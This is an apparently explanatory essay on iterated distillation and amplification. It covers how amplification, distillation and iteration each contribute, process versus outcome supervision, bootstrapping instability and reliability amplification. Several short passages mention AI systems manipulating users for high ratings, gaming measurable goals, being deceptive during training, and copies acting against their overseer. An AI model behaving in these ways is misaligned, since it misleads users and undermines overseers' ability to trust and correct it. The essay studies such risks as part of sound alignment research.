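# The role of distillation and iteration in iterated amplification

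## How iterated amplification works

Iterated amplification, often called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposed method for training a machine-learning model on tasks that are too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge. A person works on a hard question with the help of many copies of the current model. Their joint answers become training data for a new model, which replaces the old one as the person's assistant, and the cycle repeats. Paul Christiano developed the method because he hoped to build AI systems that can compete with any others and are also aligned, by which he means that they try to do what their overseer wants.

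The main texts date from 2016 to 2019. Christiano described the idealised process behind the method in January 2016 and a full training scheme in March 2017. Ajeya Cotra wrote a short summary that newcomers still use. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, October 2018) reported the first experiments. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, July 2019) proposed further experiments, starting with high-school mathematics.

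### The missing training signal

A model learns from a training signal, such as labels or rewards, that measures how well it is doing. For some tasks, a program can supply the signal, for instance by calculating the score in a game of Go. Most useful tasks have no such program, so people supply the signal by performing the task themselves (labelling images, for example) or by judging the model's attempts. But some tasks are too hard for any single person to do or to evaluate. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the examples of designing a complicated transit system and managing every detail of the security of a large computer network.

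A model trained only on long-term results would learn very slowly. A few years of economic growth provide some evidence about an economic policy, for example, but the model would get only one piece of feedback every few years. The usual alternative is to train on a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and tends to go along with what the developers want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system that is meant to benefit society in the long term but is trained on user satisfaction. If training pushes hard enough on reported satisfaction, the system may end up keeping up false appearances or manipulating users into giving high ratings.

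Iterated amplification assumes that a person who cannot do a whole task can still divide it into pieces and do the smallest ones. In OpenAI's network example, the person splits the defence of a set of servers and routers into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways in which those attacks might interact. Further splitting eventually produces questions a person can answer, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. *Machine Learning Projects on IDA*, Evans and colleagues' overview of their longer document, gives much the same requirement: people must understand in outline how to approach the task and be able to solve easy instances of it reliably. The 2018 experiments give no evidence on whether interesting real-world tasks can be divided this way, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, because a hand-written program did the splitting.

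### Amplify, distill, repeat

The overseer, H, is the person whose judgment defines what counts as a good answer, or a procedure standing in for that person. In amplification, H uses many calls to a model, A, to answer better than A would alone. Amplify(H, A) is the combined system.

In the question-answering version, H receives a question Q and poses a first subquestion, which A answers. H then poses a second subquestion based on that answer, and so on up to some fixed number k, after which H writes the final answer to Q. H chooses the subquestions and decides how to combine the subanswers. Christiano and colleagues point out that the goal of the whole training process enters only through these choices. They have no outside standard of a good answer, so the standard is implicit in how H combines the subanswers, which usually takes value judgments as well as facts.

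Amplify(H, A) is slow, since every answer costs some of H's time and many runs of the model. Distillation is the training of a fast model to reproduce the slow system's answers, or to earn high ratings from it. Iteration puts the new model to work as H's assistant in the next round. The whole method then fits on one line:

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

The first A can be random. H will get nonsense back from it, ignore the nonsense, and answer whatever questions a person can manage unaided, so the first pass through the loop amounts to Distill(H). H stays the same person throughout, and only the assistants improve. (DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learns by a similar loop, with a search algorithm doing the amplifying.)

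Cotra's example is a personal assistant. Suppose H has trained a first model, A[0], to imitate H at the job, and it does the job about as well as H would. A[0] has no skills that H lacks, but it is faster, and H can run many copies of it at once. In the first round, H manages a client's affairs with the help of these copies. One copy looks for the best time for the client's recurring team meetings, another works out what to order for lunch, and a third balances the client's budget. The copies quickly produce work of roughly the quality H would have reached by spending much longer on it, and H uses their work to make better decisions than H could have made alone. Training on the decisions of this team, Amplify(H, A[0]), produces A[1], a single model that can directly handle requests that previously required the whole team.

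In the second round, H's staff are copies of A[1]. One copy can handle a whole request of the size H previously had to split into meetings, meals and money, so H can instead divide up a larger job, such as running the client's whole office. Amplify(H, A[1]) does this job slowly, and distillation produces A[2], which does it quickly.

The method does not need a near-human A[0], although starting with one makes it easier to explain. Christiano and colleagues describe training from a random start, in which the model first learns the simple answers that H can give without help. H can then use the model to answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones, and the model learns these answers in turn. Distillation may also lose some ability in each round. According to Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), an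 explainer that includes Christiano's comments, if amplification raises ability by *a* and distillation lowers it by *d*, the round is worth running only when *a* is greater than *d*.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Distillation can work by imitation or by reinforcement learning. In distillation by imitation, the amplified system answers a question Q, and training makes the model more likely to give the same answer. In distillation by reinforcement learning, the model proposes an answer x, and the amplified system answers a new question, "How good is answer x to Q?", with a rating R. A standard algorithm, REINFORCE, then adjusts the model's parameters in the direction R × ∇ log p(x | Q), where p(x | Q) is the probability that the model gives answer x to question Q. Over many samples, this makes highly rated answers more probable and the others less probable. Hubinger (2020), in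 *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls the resulting methods imitative amplification and approval-based amplification.

In a comment in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Christiano calls maximising the overseer's approval "my preferred approach to distillation". He adds that the overseer should be a team of human and AI, since an unaided human would not understand what the model was doing. The 2018 experiments instead used imitation, in the form of supervised learning, and readers often take imitation to be the standard version.

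William Saunders, posting as William_S (2019), argued in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* that the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning matters very little in principle. He claimed that with perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both methods produce the answer that the amplified system would rate highest. In his version of imitation, the amplified system draws many candidate answers, rates each one and keeps the best, which the model then learns to output.

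Wei Dai and Rohin Shah replied in the comments that this is not imitation. Shah thought it looked like reinforcement learning that explores by random search. He suggested that imitation would mean asking the amplified system many questions, recording its answers, and training on the pairs. Dai asked what happens if the amplified system considers only a few candidates because its designers worry about what a wider search might find. Its answer will then usually not be the one it would rate highest, and a faithful imitator should give the same answer. William_S responded that H could run an exhaustive search, so imitation allows one by default. One could tell H to search narrowly, but that might reduce capability, and someone would first have to work out what a safe limited search looks like.

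Dai and Shah seem right about the word. Imitation copies what the amplified system does, while reinforcement learning finds what that system would approve of. These are the same only if the amplified system already gives the answers it would approve of most. The reply still matters because it means a system trained by imitation is only as restrained as the behaviour it copies.

Shah was also puzzled by the use of reinforcement learning, which is usually useful for long sequences of actions, where the algorithm has to work out which action deserves credit for a much later reward. Here the model gives one answer and gets one rating. Christiano replied that the model writes its answer one word at a time, so the algorithm still needs the REINFORCE machinery, whatever the problem is called. In Shah's restatement, the state is the question plus the answer so far, each action appends a word, and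 the reward is zero for every action except the last, which receives the rating.

With finite computation, imitation and reinforcement learning behave differently. William_S expects imitation to learn faster when human data has already given the model a good start, because the model then doesn't need to explore. He expects reinforcement learning to be faster when that start is poor or the demonstrations are hard to reproduce exactly. Dai raised a more worrying difference. If the amplified system mistakenly gives a bad answer a high rating, a long enough run of REINFORCE will eventually sample that answer and make it more likely. William_S agreed, and thought his version of imitation had the same problem. The danger is less direct in Shah's simpler version because distillation itself doesn't search for highly rated answers, though a search run by H could still find the bad one.

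### HCH, the ideal behind the method

The trained model should approximate what Christiano calls HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". HCH gives the answer that a person, H, would give if H could ask HCH subquestions. Expanding this definition produces a tree of copies of H.

*My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* calls this person Rosa. Take a tree three levels deep in which everyone above the bottom may consult two copies, and give it the job of defending a network:

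- Rosa, at the top, has the whole problem. She asks one copy about attacks on the servers and the other about attacks on the routers.
- Each of these copies, Rosa′, has one of those questions and splits it again, perhaps by asking for a check of two different log files.
- Each of the four copies at the bottom, Rosa″, looks at one log file and answers without help.

The answers then go back up the tree. Each Rosa′ combines two reports into a view of the servers or of the routers, and Rosa combines the two views into a plan without ever seeing a log file. The tree contains 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 people.

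The training loop builds the same tree one level at a time. If A[0] is useless, H consults two copies of the current model in each round, and imitation is perfect, then A[1] does the work of one person, H alone. A[2] imitates H with two copies of A[1], or three people, and A[3] imitates H with two copies of A[2], or seven. In general, A[n] does the work of 2ⁿ − 1 people, although H never has to split a question more than once in any round. The finished model need not contain anything like the tree. Christiano and colleagues expect it to learn its own way of reaching the answers, which they consider an advantage because splitting a problem into separate pieces is often inefficient.

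The full HCH tree has no bottom level, so nobody can build it. Hubinger notes that imitative amplification reaches it only in the limit of infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. The questions also have to get easier on the way down, because if every copy passed its question down unchanged, the tree would grow forever without any copy working on the question. Christiano once guessed that a finite tree with ten levels, ten consultations per person and one day of thought each might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could also pass references to one another's work. He added that it is hard to know and that most people are less optimistic.

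Hubinger works out that approval-based amplification tends to a tree in which people alternate with models, which is not in general the same as HCH. Each model gives the answers that will win the approval of a person, who in turn consults an earlier model trained in the same way. The limit is HCH if the person rates each answer by how close it is to what they would have said before seeing it, but such a rating is a form of imitation. HCH is therefore a fair picture of the limit of imitative amplification, but a much looser one for the approval-based version, which Christiano prefers.

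### A family of algorithms

Christiano has described iterated amplification as a very general framework with two parts to fill in: an amplification procedure, which makes an agent more capable, and a distillation procedure, which uses a strong expert to train an efficient agent. Each procedure's output is the other's input. His main candidate for amplification is splitting questions and delegating the parts to copies of the agent, but he allows for many others and does not consider even the human essential. By this standard, recursive reward modelling, a DeepMind proposal in which trained assistants help people evaluate the next system, is an instance of iterated amplification. Debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, is not, although Christiano expects that debate and iterated amplification will probably either both work or both fail.

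The name thus covers a family of algorithms that differ in their schedule as well as in their parts. The schedule affects how the method handles bootstrapping, in which a model trains on targets that depend on its own outputs. In the staged design, amplification, distillation and iteration run as distinct phases and produce a sequence of separate models, as in Cotra's example. In the single-run design, which Christiano and colleagues used for their experiments, one model trains continuously while also serving as H's assistant. Training within amplification, which Hubinger included in his own proposal, updates the model on answers produced while the amplified system is still working through its tree of questions.

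## What each of the three steps contributes

Removing distillation, amplification or iteration, one at a time, shows how much the method depends on each of them.

### Without distillation

Suppose H answers each question with the help of 10 calls to an assistant. Without distillation, the only way to get a better answer is to give every assistant 10 assistants of its own, and so on down. Two levels take 100 calls at the bottom, and five take 100,000. With five levels, someone also has to split the 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 questions at the higher levels. All this work has to be repeated for each new question, whereas a distilled model that has learned to give the same answers needs only one call per question.

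Ten calls is far fewer than Christiano imagined when he described the full scheme in 2017. In his description, H thinks for an hour and consults the model thousands of times. At 1,000 consultations per answer, two levels require a million calls and five require 10¹⁵.

The comparison leaves out the work of training the distilled model. Developers do each round of training once, while the tree has to be run again for every question. A small tree could still take less work for a question that comes up only once.

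Rohin Shah explained the method without distillation using an even simpler example, which involves no machine. Shah answers a question after thinking about it for one day, and amplification doubles his thinking time, so after *t* doublings he has 2ᵗ days. He imagined trying to match Issa, the forum user he was replying to, on a subject that Issa knew well and he did not, such as the culture of Wikipedia. After 13 doublings he would have 8,192 days, or about 22 years, which is roughly as long as Issa had been alive. Shah hoped this would be more than enough time to catch up.

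In this example, Shah's ability grows without distillation, but the answer takes 22 years, and one more doubling would increase that to 45. If distillation followed each doubling, a model would learn to give in one day the answer that had taken two. Each new doubling would then start from one day, so no answer would take more than two days.

The 2018 experiments show the same thing on a small scale. Christiano and colleagues used five toy tasks and report that running the decompositions directly, as a recursive program, is not efficient for any of them. In one task, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new place, and the question is where item x ends up after k moves. To find where x is after 62 moves, H asks where it is after 31, then asks where it goes from there after 31 more. An odd number such as 63 takes one extra move. Splitting 63 moves all the way down takes exactly 63 lookups of the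 rule, the same number as moving the item one step at a time. Splitting the question saves no work until a model has learned to answer the half-sized question in one call.

In another of the tasks, finding the length of the shortest route between two points in a network, the splitting would never finish without a trained model. One subquestion asks which point comes first on the route, and H's procedure for answering it begins by asking the same subquestion again. A trained model immediately returns a guess, which may be wrong. H compares the guess with another candidate, sometimes a random neighbour of the starting point, and keeps whichever looks better. The model then trains on the improved guess and makes a better one next time.

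### Without amplification

Without amplification, H trains a first model, the first model trains a second, and so on. Christiano claims that a trained agent can do roughly the tasks that its overseer can do and that the learning algorithm can learn.

Suppose H can draft contracts, balance budgets and calm an angry client, while the algorithm can learn to draft contracts, balance budgets and play chess. The trained model will be able to draft contracts and balance budgets. It won't be able to calm the client, because the algorithm can't learn how, or play chess, because H can't teach it. Christiano speaks of an intersection because abilities don't lie on a single scale, so each of two agents may be better than the other at something.

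If this model then oversaw the next one and the copying were exact, the second model would also handle contracts and budgets, and capability would stay the same from one model to the next. But real copying is imperfect, so Christiano expects a sequence of weaker and weaker agents. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the model was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. Without amplification to make up for these losses, they would accumulate.

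The claim is only approximate, because a model that learns from ratings can outdo its overseer at tasks where a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. But it can't keep improving this way, since it will eventually reach answers that the overseer can't judge.

Amplification therefore has to supply the improvement, but it can be very inefficient. Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten copies working together do 10% better than one, their answers are a useful training signal. They also expect copies of a model to be easier to organise than people. The copies can work one after another, which helps with tasks that are hard to do in parallel. Training also gives every copy the same job, solving whatever problem it receives, so there are no office politics or conflicting preferences to manage.

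A small gain in every round might still not be enough, because the gains could shrink. If a model's ability went from 1 to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, it would improve forever and never reach 2. Christiano's 2017 argument rules this out with two conditions:

- For every level of ability below the maximum, there is some agent below that level whose amplified version is above it.
- Amplifying a better agent never gives a worse result than amplifying a weaker one.

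Under the first condition, some agent below 2, say at 1.9, must rise above 2 when H amplifies it. Under the second condition, once the series has passed 1.9, it will pass 2 as well. The series then keeps rising until it reaches the limit of what the learning algorithm can learn. Christiano's argument is informal, and it doesn't show that a person who splits questions meets the two conditions.

### Without iteration

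Without iteration, H amplifies once, distils once and stops. Suppose the goal is to prove Fermat's last theorem and the starting model can solve exam questions. In an hour, H might use the model to solve problems that can be split into exam questions. Distillation then gives a model that solves those problems directly, but it is still far from proving the theorem. Further rounds would reach harder problems, although nobody can guarantee that such a proof divides into steps of this kind.

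The number of rounds the method needs depends partly on the size of the amplification step. If H can make only a fixed number of calls per round, the method needs many rounds to draw on a large amount of work. If the number of calls can grow freely, one very large round could in principle do the same work.

Chantiel, a user of the forum LessWrong, argued for a single enormous round of amplification. A large enough group of imitated people with unlimited time should be able to solve practically anything that HCH could. Imitating 100 or 1,000 top researchers might be enough, since a small number of them often account for much of the progress in a field. There would be only one distillation, so errors would not compound from round to round. If running the imitations took too much computation, a second system could learn to approximate the result. Physicists take similar shortcuts when they simulate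 gravity, treating a distant cluster of objects as one mass and ignoring objects too small to matter.

Chantiel recognised that good training data for this second system would take a lot of computation to produce, and this turns out to be the main weakness of the plan. Suppose that distillation needs 10,000 examples, and that each final answer should draw on five levels of splitting, with each split making 10 calls. One large round then needs 10,000 × 100,000 calls at the bottom level, or a billion. Five ordinary rounds need 5 × 10,000 × 10 calls, or 500,000, plus four extra training runs. The large round makes 2,000 times as many calls because the number of calls multiplies with each level, whereas distilling between levels means that the calls only add up.

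Chantiel suggested that the second system could practise on computations small enough to run in full, but it would then have to handle far larger computations than any it had trained on. Developers could avoid this by increasing the size gradually and using the system's own approximations as training data for the next size up, but that would reintroduce iteration.

The replies to Chantiel were about the quality of the imitations. Perfect copies of people would make the problem easier, but realistic ones would resemble people only vaguely and behave sensibly only in familiar situations and for short periods. Much of the purpose of the more elaborate designs is to make something safe and useful out of such imitations. Chantiel accepted that iteration could be valuable if the imitations were that limited, especially if they were unreliable even in narrow situations.

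Another reply suggested that repeated amplification might draw different starting models towards the same few end points. Flaws in the first model would then matter less, though the reply acknowledged that this helps only if the end points are good. A better chess model wins more games, but general intelligence has no such measure. The nearest substitutes are thinking for longer and conferring with others. Chantiel still did not see why iteration was the more promising of the two strategies, given the errors it adds.

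Whether a single round of distillation is practical probably depends on depth. With one level and 100 imitated researchers, producing 10,000 examples would take only a million calls, and a single round would avoid the losses of repeated distillation. At five levels or more, the number of calls makes a single round look infeasible.

### What distillation throws away

Christiano and colleagues write that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training". The distilled model may reach its answers in a completely different way.

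In the task with 64 items, the full tree leaves a record of 63 lookups. If the final answer is wrong, someone can go through the record and find the bad lookup. A distilled model might instead learn that item x returns to its starting place every five moves, so 63 moves have the same effect as three. That would be an improvement, but the model outputs only the final position. A high accuracy score doesn't show whether the model found this shortcut or relies on a rough pattern that will fail on other rules.

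A computer can check the answer to a toy problem, so losing the intermediate steps does little harm there. The loss matters more in the example of defending a network. The full tree contains a report on every log file and a note of how each copy of H combined the reports below it. If the final plan neglects one of the routers, a reviewer can trace the mistake back to the copy of H who missed the intrusion. The distilled model produces only the plan. It could also produce an explanation on request, but that would be another learned answer and might not describe how the model arrived at the plan.

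H can recover some of the missing reasoning by splitting the question again and comparing the new answer with the model's. But the new subanswers also come from a distilled model, so the reasoning behind them is just as hidden. This loss matters because iterated amplification is meant for tasks whose answers people can't judge directly, and the small steps were supposed to let people judge them.

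### Leaving distillation out on purpose

Some researchers would therefore keep the steps visible while the system is in use, even though this takes more computation. *The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation that works on AI tools for reasoning, contrasts two ways of supervising a system. In outcome supervision, developers adjust the whole system until its final results score well. In process supervision, they divide the task into steps that people understand and evaluate each step separately.

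Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope in this second way. They had no record of earlier telescopes just like it, so they relied on a well-understood plan and well-understood modules. Ought's own example is a review of the evidence on iron supplements. The system first clarifies the question and searches for papers. It then checks whether each study covers similar people, whether it is a randomised trial or an analysis of several trials, and how likely it is to be biased. Finally, it drops the studies that fail and combines the rest. A reader who doubts the conclusion can check which studies the system dropped and why.

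Dividing a system into parts with sensible names doesn't ensure that the parts do what their names suggest. MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, has a component that looks like a model of the world because it takes a state and an action and returns the next state. But training adjusts all of MuZero's components together to earn reward, so, as Ought points out, the "states" need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, as long as the components together predict good moves.

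Ought gives two main reasons to prefer process supervision. It works for tasks such as long-range forecasting, where outcomes arrive too late to train on, and there is no outcome measure for the system to game. Both reasons also apply, at least in part, to iterated amplification with distillation, because the training target comes from how H combines subanswers and requires no outcome data. The extra benefit of leaving distillation out is that people can still inspect the steps after training.

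Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, argued for the same benefit in language-model agents. These are programs that call a language model many times, with each call doing a task that a person can understand and passing on its result in a form that a person can read. His example was AutoGPT, an early agent of this kind, which pursues a goal through individual steps that a human would rate highly. He gave several reasons to think such agents are unusually safe:

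- The model's guesses about what people would do affect every step, so the agent should avoid a sub-plan that people would find unacceptable.
- Nobody has to give the agent a measurable goal, which would tempt it to raise the measurement by illegitimate means.
- A given level of ability needs a weaker underlying model, and Christiano thinks a weaker model is less likely to be deceptive, meaning that it behaves well in training while pursuing other aims.
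- People can see more of what the system is doing and have more places to intervene.

Christiano still saw a role for distillation. He wrote that for about seven years, training other models on feedback from such agents had seemed to him the easiest path to safety. The agent would be the amplified system, and the model trained on its feedback would be the distilled one.

Developers can also distil some levels and leave others visible. In Ought's example of a search engine, people first write down an ideal process for judging a result, with subquestions such as whether the author is an expert in the field. They then distil each subquestion into its own small network and keep the overall process as it is. The same compromise would make the five-level tree practical to run. If developers distil the bottom three levels and keep the top two, the system makes 100 calls at its lowest visible level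 instead of 100,000. A reviewer can read every question and answer down to that level, but each of the 100 answers hides the work of 1,000 bottom-level calls.

Splitting a task into smaller parts doesn't always make a system easier to understand. At the extreme, each copy of H could act as a single logic gate in a computer. A person could then easily check every step without learning anything about what the computer was doing. Christiano limits his argument to systems whose parts do tasks that are meaningful to people.

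Ivan Vendrov doubts that process-based systems stay easier to understand as they grow. He thinks that if he knew what outcome a machine-learning system was optimised for, and in what environment, he could probably predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. He also expects it to be easier to generate inputs that make the machine-learning system fail, and so to guard against them. On this view, people might do better to spend their limited time specifying the outcome.

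Vendrov has a point about size. At a minute each, reading 11,111 decisions about how to split questions would take about 185 hours, and nobody will do that for one answer. But a reviewer can follow one suspicious branch of a tree without reading the others, which is impossible with a distilled model. His alternative also requires an outcome that someone can specify and measure, while iterated amplification is meant for tasks without one.

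Competition may be a bigger obstacle than complexity. Ought concedes that developers can almost always improve a system on any one metric by training all its parts together, end-to-end, and that the parts then soon lose their separate meanings. Systems trained this way have already replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. Ought hopes that one part of an advanced process-based system could review proposed changes and reject those that blur the roles of the other parts, but admits that this safeguard is much weaker than the pressure towards end-to-end training.

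A critic who replied to Christiano's essay likewise expected developers to train agents end to end with reinforcement learning, so that the model would absorb the planning people had laid out in separate steps. AI companies have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on whether its final answer passes a check. An agent trained this way may still write out its steps in ordinary language. But the training rewards the final result, so Christiano's second reason no longer holds, and the steps need not mean what they appear to mean.

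## Bootstrapping and the problems it causes

Iterated amplification trains a model without an external set of correct answers. The model learns from answers that H assembles from the model's own earlier answers, so its mistakes can enter the training data that should correct them. Researchers in reinforcement learning have struggled for decades with a similar problem, whose source they call bootstrapping.

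### Estimates built on estimates

Q-learning is a standard algorithm for learning which actions pay off in the long run. It keeps an estimate, q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After the action, the learner receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and moves its estimate towards this target:

r + γ max q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new situation, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward comes from the environment, but the other term is an estimate from the same network that the target is used to train.

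Suppose a move in a game earns 1 point and leads to a position that the network values at 10. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the position is actually worth 2, the target should have been 2.8, but training still pushes the move's estimated value towards 10. The learner could avoid this by playing to the end and counting the points. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* describes methods like Q-learning as updating estimates partly from other learned estimates, "without waiting for a final outcome".

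Bootstrapping, then, means training a model on targets that depend on the model's own outputs. In iterated amplification, the target for a question Q is whatever H makes of the model's answers to the subquestions:

A(Q) ← H's combination of A(Q₁), …, A(Qₖ)

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as very similar to Expert Iteration, the approach behind AlphaGo Zero, which they call closely analogous to the Q-learning update. But every Q-learning target includes a real reward, whereas in iterated amplification outside information comes only from H and any facts H can look up.

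Christiano has also used the word "bootstrapping" favourably. Slides from January 2017 give the whole scheme the heading "Bootstrapping reward functions for RL", meaning that it starts with a weak agent and builds up to stronger ones (Christiano, 2017). The favourable and worrying senses describe the same process, because a method that builds on its earlier results also builds on the mistakes in them.

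### Targets that move

A bootstrapped target can change during training, unlike a label in ordinary supervised learning, where a picture of a cat stays labeled "cat" however much the model changes. In the 2018 task with 64 items, the target for 62 moves comes from the model's answers for 31. If a training update alters those answers, the target changes too, even though the rule and H stay the same.

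The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the resulting instability arises because bootstrapping methods typically don't minimise any fixed objective. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) likewise calls bootstrapping with a network that keeps changing the central difficulty of deep Q-learning.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains the problem using an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) that is small enough to work through by hand. One situation leads to a second, which usually leads back to itself. There are no rewards, so both situations are worth 0. The learner has one adjustable number, w, and estimates the value of the first situation as w and the second as 2w. The correct setting is w = 0.

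Suppose w starts at 1, γ is 0.9, and the learner trains only on the first situation. The target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the learner raises w to 1.8. This also raises the value of the second situation to 3.6, which makes the next target 3.24. After ten updates, w is about 357 and still growing.

The example combines bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy learning, which Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad. Function approximation uses one set of parameters for many situations, so correcting one estimate disturbs the rest. Off-policy learning means training on a different mix of situations from the one the learner's own behaviour would produce. If the learner in the example trained on situations as often as it met them, it would update the second one several times for each update to the first, and w would shrink to 0. Such on-policy training doesn't always prevent divergence, and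 the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) cites a case in which it fails.

Iterated amplification has the first two ingredients, and whether it has something like the third depends on the training questions. If H keeps asking a kind of subquestion that training rarely covers, nothing corrects the model's answers to it, yet H keeps using them to build targets. Christiano and colleagues chose their questions so that every subquestion also had a reasonable chance of appearing as a training question. They say that in a realistic setting, the designer would have to construct such a set of questions.

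Van Hasselt and colleagues trained networks on 57 Atari games to see how often the triad causes problems in practice, with 336 configurations per game and three runs of each. They set the rewards and the discount so that no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning, 61% of runs produced estimates above that limit. Far fewer did when a separate, rarely updated copy of the network supplied the targets. Estimates frequently passed a million but typically came down again, and none grew without bound. Runaway growth therefore seems rare in deep networks, but long periods of badly wrong targets are common, at least in games with real rewards.

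Moving targets did less harm in the 2018 amplification experiments, where training was stable on all five toy tasks. As a precaution, the sub-answers came from an average of recent versions of the model. The structure of the questions probably helped too. H can work out the result of two or three moves from lookups alone, so those targets never change. Once the model has learned them, the targets for four to seven moves settle, then those for eight to fifteen, and so on. A question whose subquestions include the question itself, like the one about the first step on the shortest route, has no such fixed starting point.

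To reduce the work for H, Christiano and colleagues trained a human predictor, H′, which imitates how H splits questions and combines answers. Because H′ has to predict H's reaction to the model's current sub-answers, they had to keep updating H′ too as long as the model kept changing.

### Useless sub-answers early in training

A randomly initialised model returns nonsense, which H has to detect. In the toy tasks, H returned "?" whenever the sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. For example, to find the distance from x to y, H asks the model for the first point on the route. If that point isn't directly connected to x, the sub-answer must be wrong, so H returns "?" instead of a made-up distance.

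A model can easily learn to predict "?" without learning the task, so Christiano and colleagues left question marks out of the accuracy score that decided when to make the tasks harder. They started with problems of size 8 and increased the size, up to 64, whenever the model matched at least 85% of its training answers. Ordinary supervised learning also needed this gradual increase in difficulty, so it wasn't specific to bootstrapping.

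The check catches only errors that H can recognize. A point that isn't connected to x is obviously wrong, but a connected point on a needlessly long route passes the check. In the example of defending a network, a half-trained model might give a plausible but mistaken account of a log file, which would be worse for H than obvious gibberish because gibberish is easy to ignore.

### Errors passed upward

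Even a well-trained model makes some mistakes, and H's answer can inherit every one of them. Suppose that an answer is correct only if two sub-answers are correct, and that each round adds an independent 1% chance of a new error. If pₙ is the model's accuracy after round n, then

p₁ = 0.99 and pₙ₊₁ = 0.99 × pₙ²

The solution is pₙ = 0.99^(2ⁿ − 1). The exponent is the number of people in the HCH tree where each person has two assistants, since every person's contribution has to be right. After five rounds there are 31 contributions.

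| Rounds | Contributions | Accuracy with 1% error | Accuracy with 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.01% | 36% |

Making the model ten times as reliable greatly improves accuracy after five rounds, but it allows only about three more rounds before accuracy falls to the same level. Accuracy falls faster when each answer needs more correct sub-answers. With ten instead of two, a 1% error rate reduces accuracy to about 33% after three rounds.

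The 64-item task fits the first assumption almost perfectly, since an error in either half of the moves makes the result wrong. Many realistic questions are less sensitive to individual errors. H might weigh ten considerations about a transit system and reach the same verdict even if one estimate of construction costs is wrong. H can also catch some errors by comparing sub-answers.

The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because the sub-answers come from copies of the same model, which are likely to fail on the same kinds of question. This correlation raises the calculated accuracy. If the two sub-answers were always right or wrong together, accuracy after five rounds would be 0.99⁵, or about 95%. But it also makes errors harder for H to catch, because a second copy that makes the same mistake will seem to confirm the first.

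The error rate also won't stay at 1%, since it may rise as the questions get harder and further training can lower it. Christiano and colleagues found that the amplified system's accuracy on two or three moves quickly approached 100%. At each further level, the system needed several correct answers from the model, so it was slightly less accurate than the model had been one level down. Five levels separate the easiest questions in this task from the hardest, so a new 1% error at each would have limited accuracy to about 73%. The formula is best read as a warning about long chains in which every step matters, not as a forecast for iterated amplification as a whole.

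### Reliability amplification

In October 2016, Christiano proposed an answer called reliability amplification, which aims to combine copies of a model that usually works into a system that fails less often. He had in mind a model that occasionally acts against its overseer, a risk that could also grow from round to round, but the same arithmetic applies to unintentional mistakes.

In his simplest version, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. They then hold an approval vote, in which each copy can endorse as many proposals as it likes, and the system picks at random among those with the most endorsements. If each copy has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance that exactly one is bad is about 3%, and the chance that two or more are bad is about 0.03%, which is small enough to neglect. If the system chose among the three proposals at random, a single bad copy's proposal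 would win a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would still be 1%. If the two good copies recognised good proposals well enough to reduce that chance to one in ten, the failure rate would fall to about 0.3%.

In the best case, the two good copies always win the vote. If we add such a vote to the earlier calculation, a 1% error rate in the model becomes about 0.03% in the sub-answers that H sees. The next round doubles that and adds its own 1%, giving about 1.06%, which the next vote again reduces to about 0.03%. After five rounds, the model's accuracy is still near 99%, compared with 73% without voting.

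The same method protects computers from faulty components, but a vote among AI models is harder to arrange. A calculation has one correct result, so the working machines agree, but a question such as how to defend a network may have 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies choose among them at random and those with good answers can't agree on one, no vote can reduce the 1% failure rate. The copies must also have similar abilities, since a bad copy much cleverer than the others might persuade them to accept a bad answer.

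Tasks with many steps add another difficulty, because each copy may have a different plan. Choosing one copy's first step commits the group to that copy's plan, and if that copy later fails, the others can't continue it. Christiano therefore requires the copies to agree on a shared plan that any of them could carry on.

This discussion leaves less time for the actual problem. Suppose one round of amplification adds 5 units of ability and multiplies the error rate by 10, while one vote divides the error rate by 10 but loses 3 units of ability. Together they add 2 units and leave the error rate unchanged. If each vote divided the error rate by only about 3.2, cancelling the increase would take two votes and lose 6 units, leaving the model worse than before. For the model to improve without becoming less reliable, amplification has to add more ability than voting loses in reversing the resulting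 increase in errors. Christiano thought this plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

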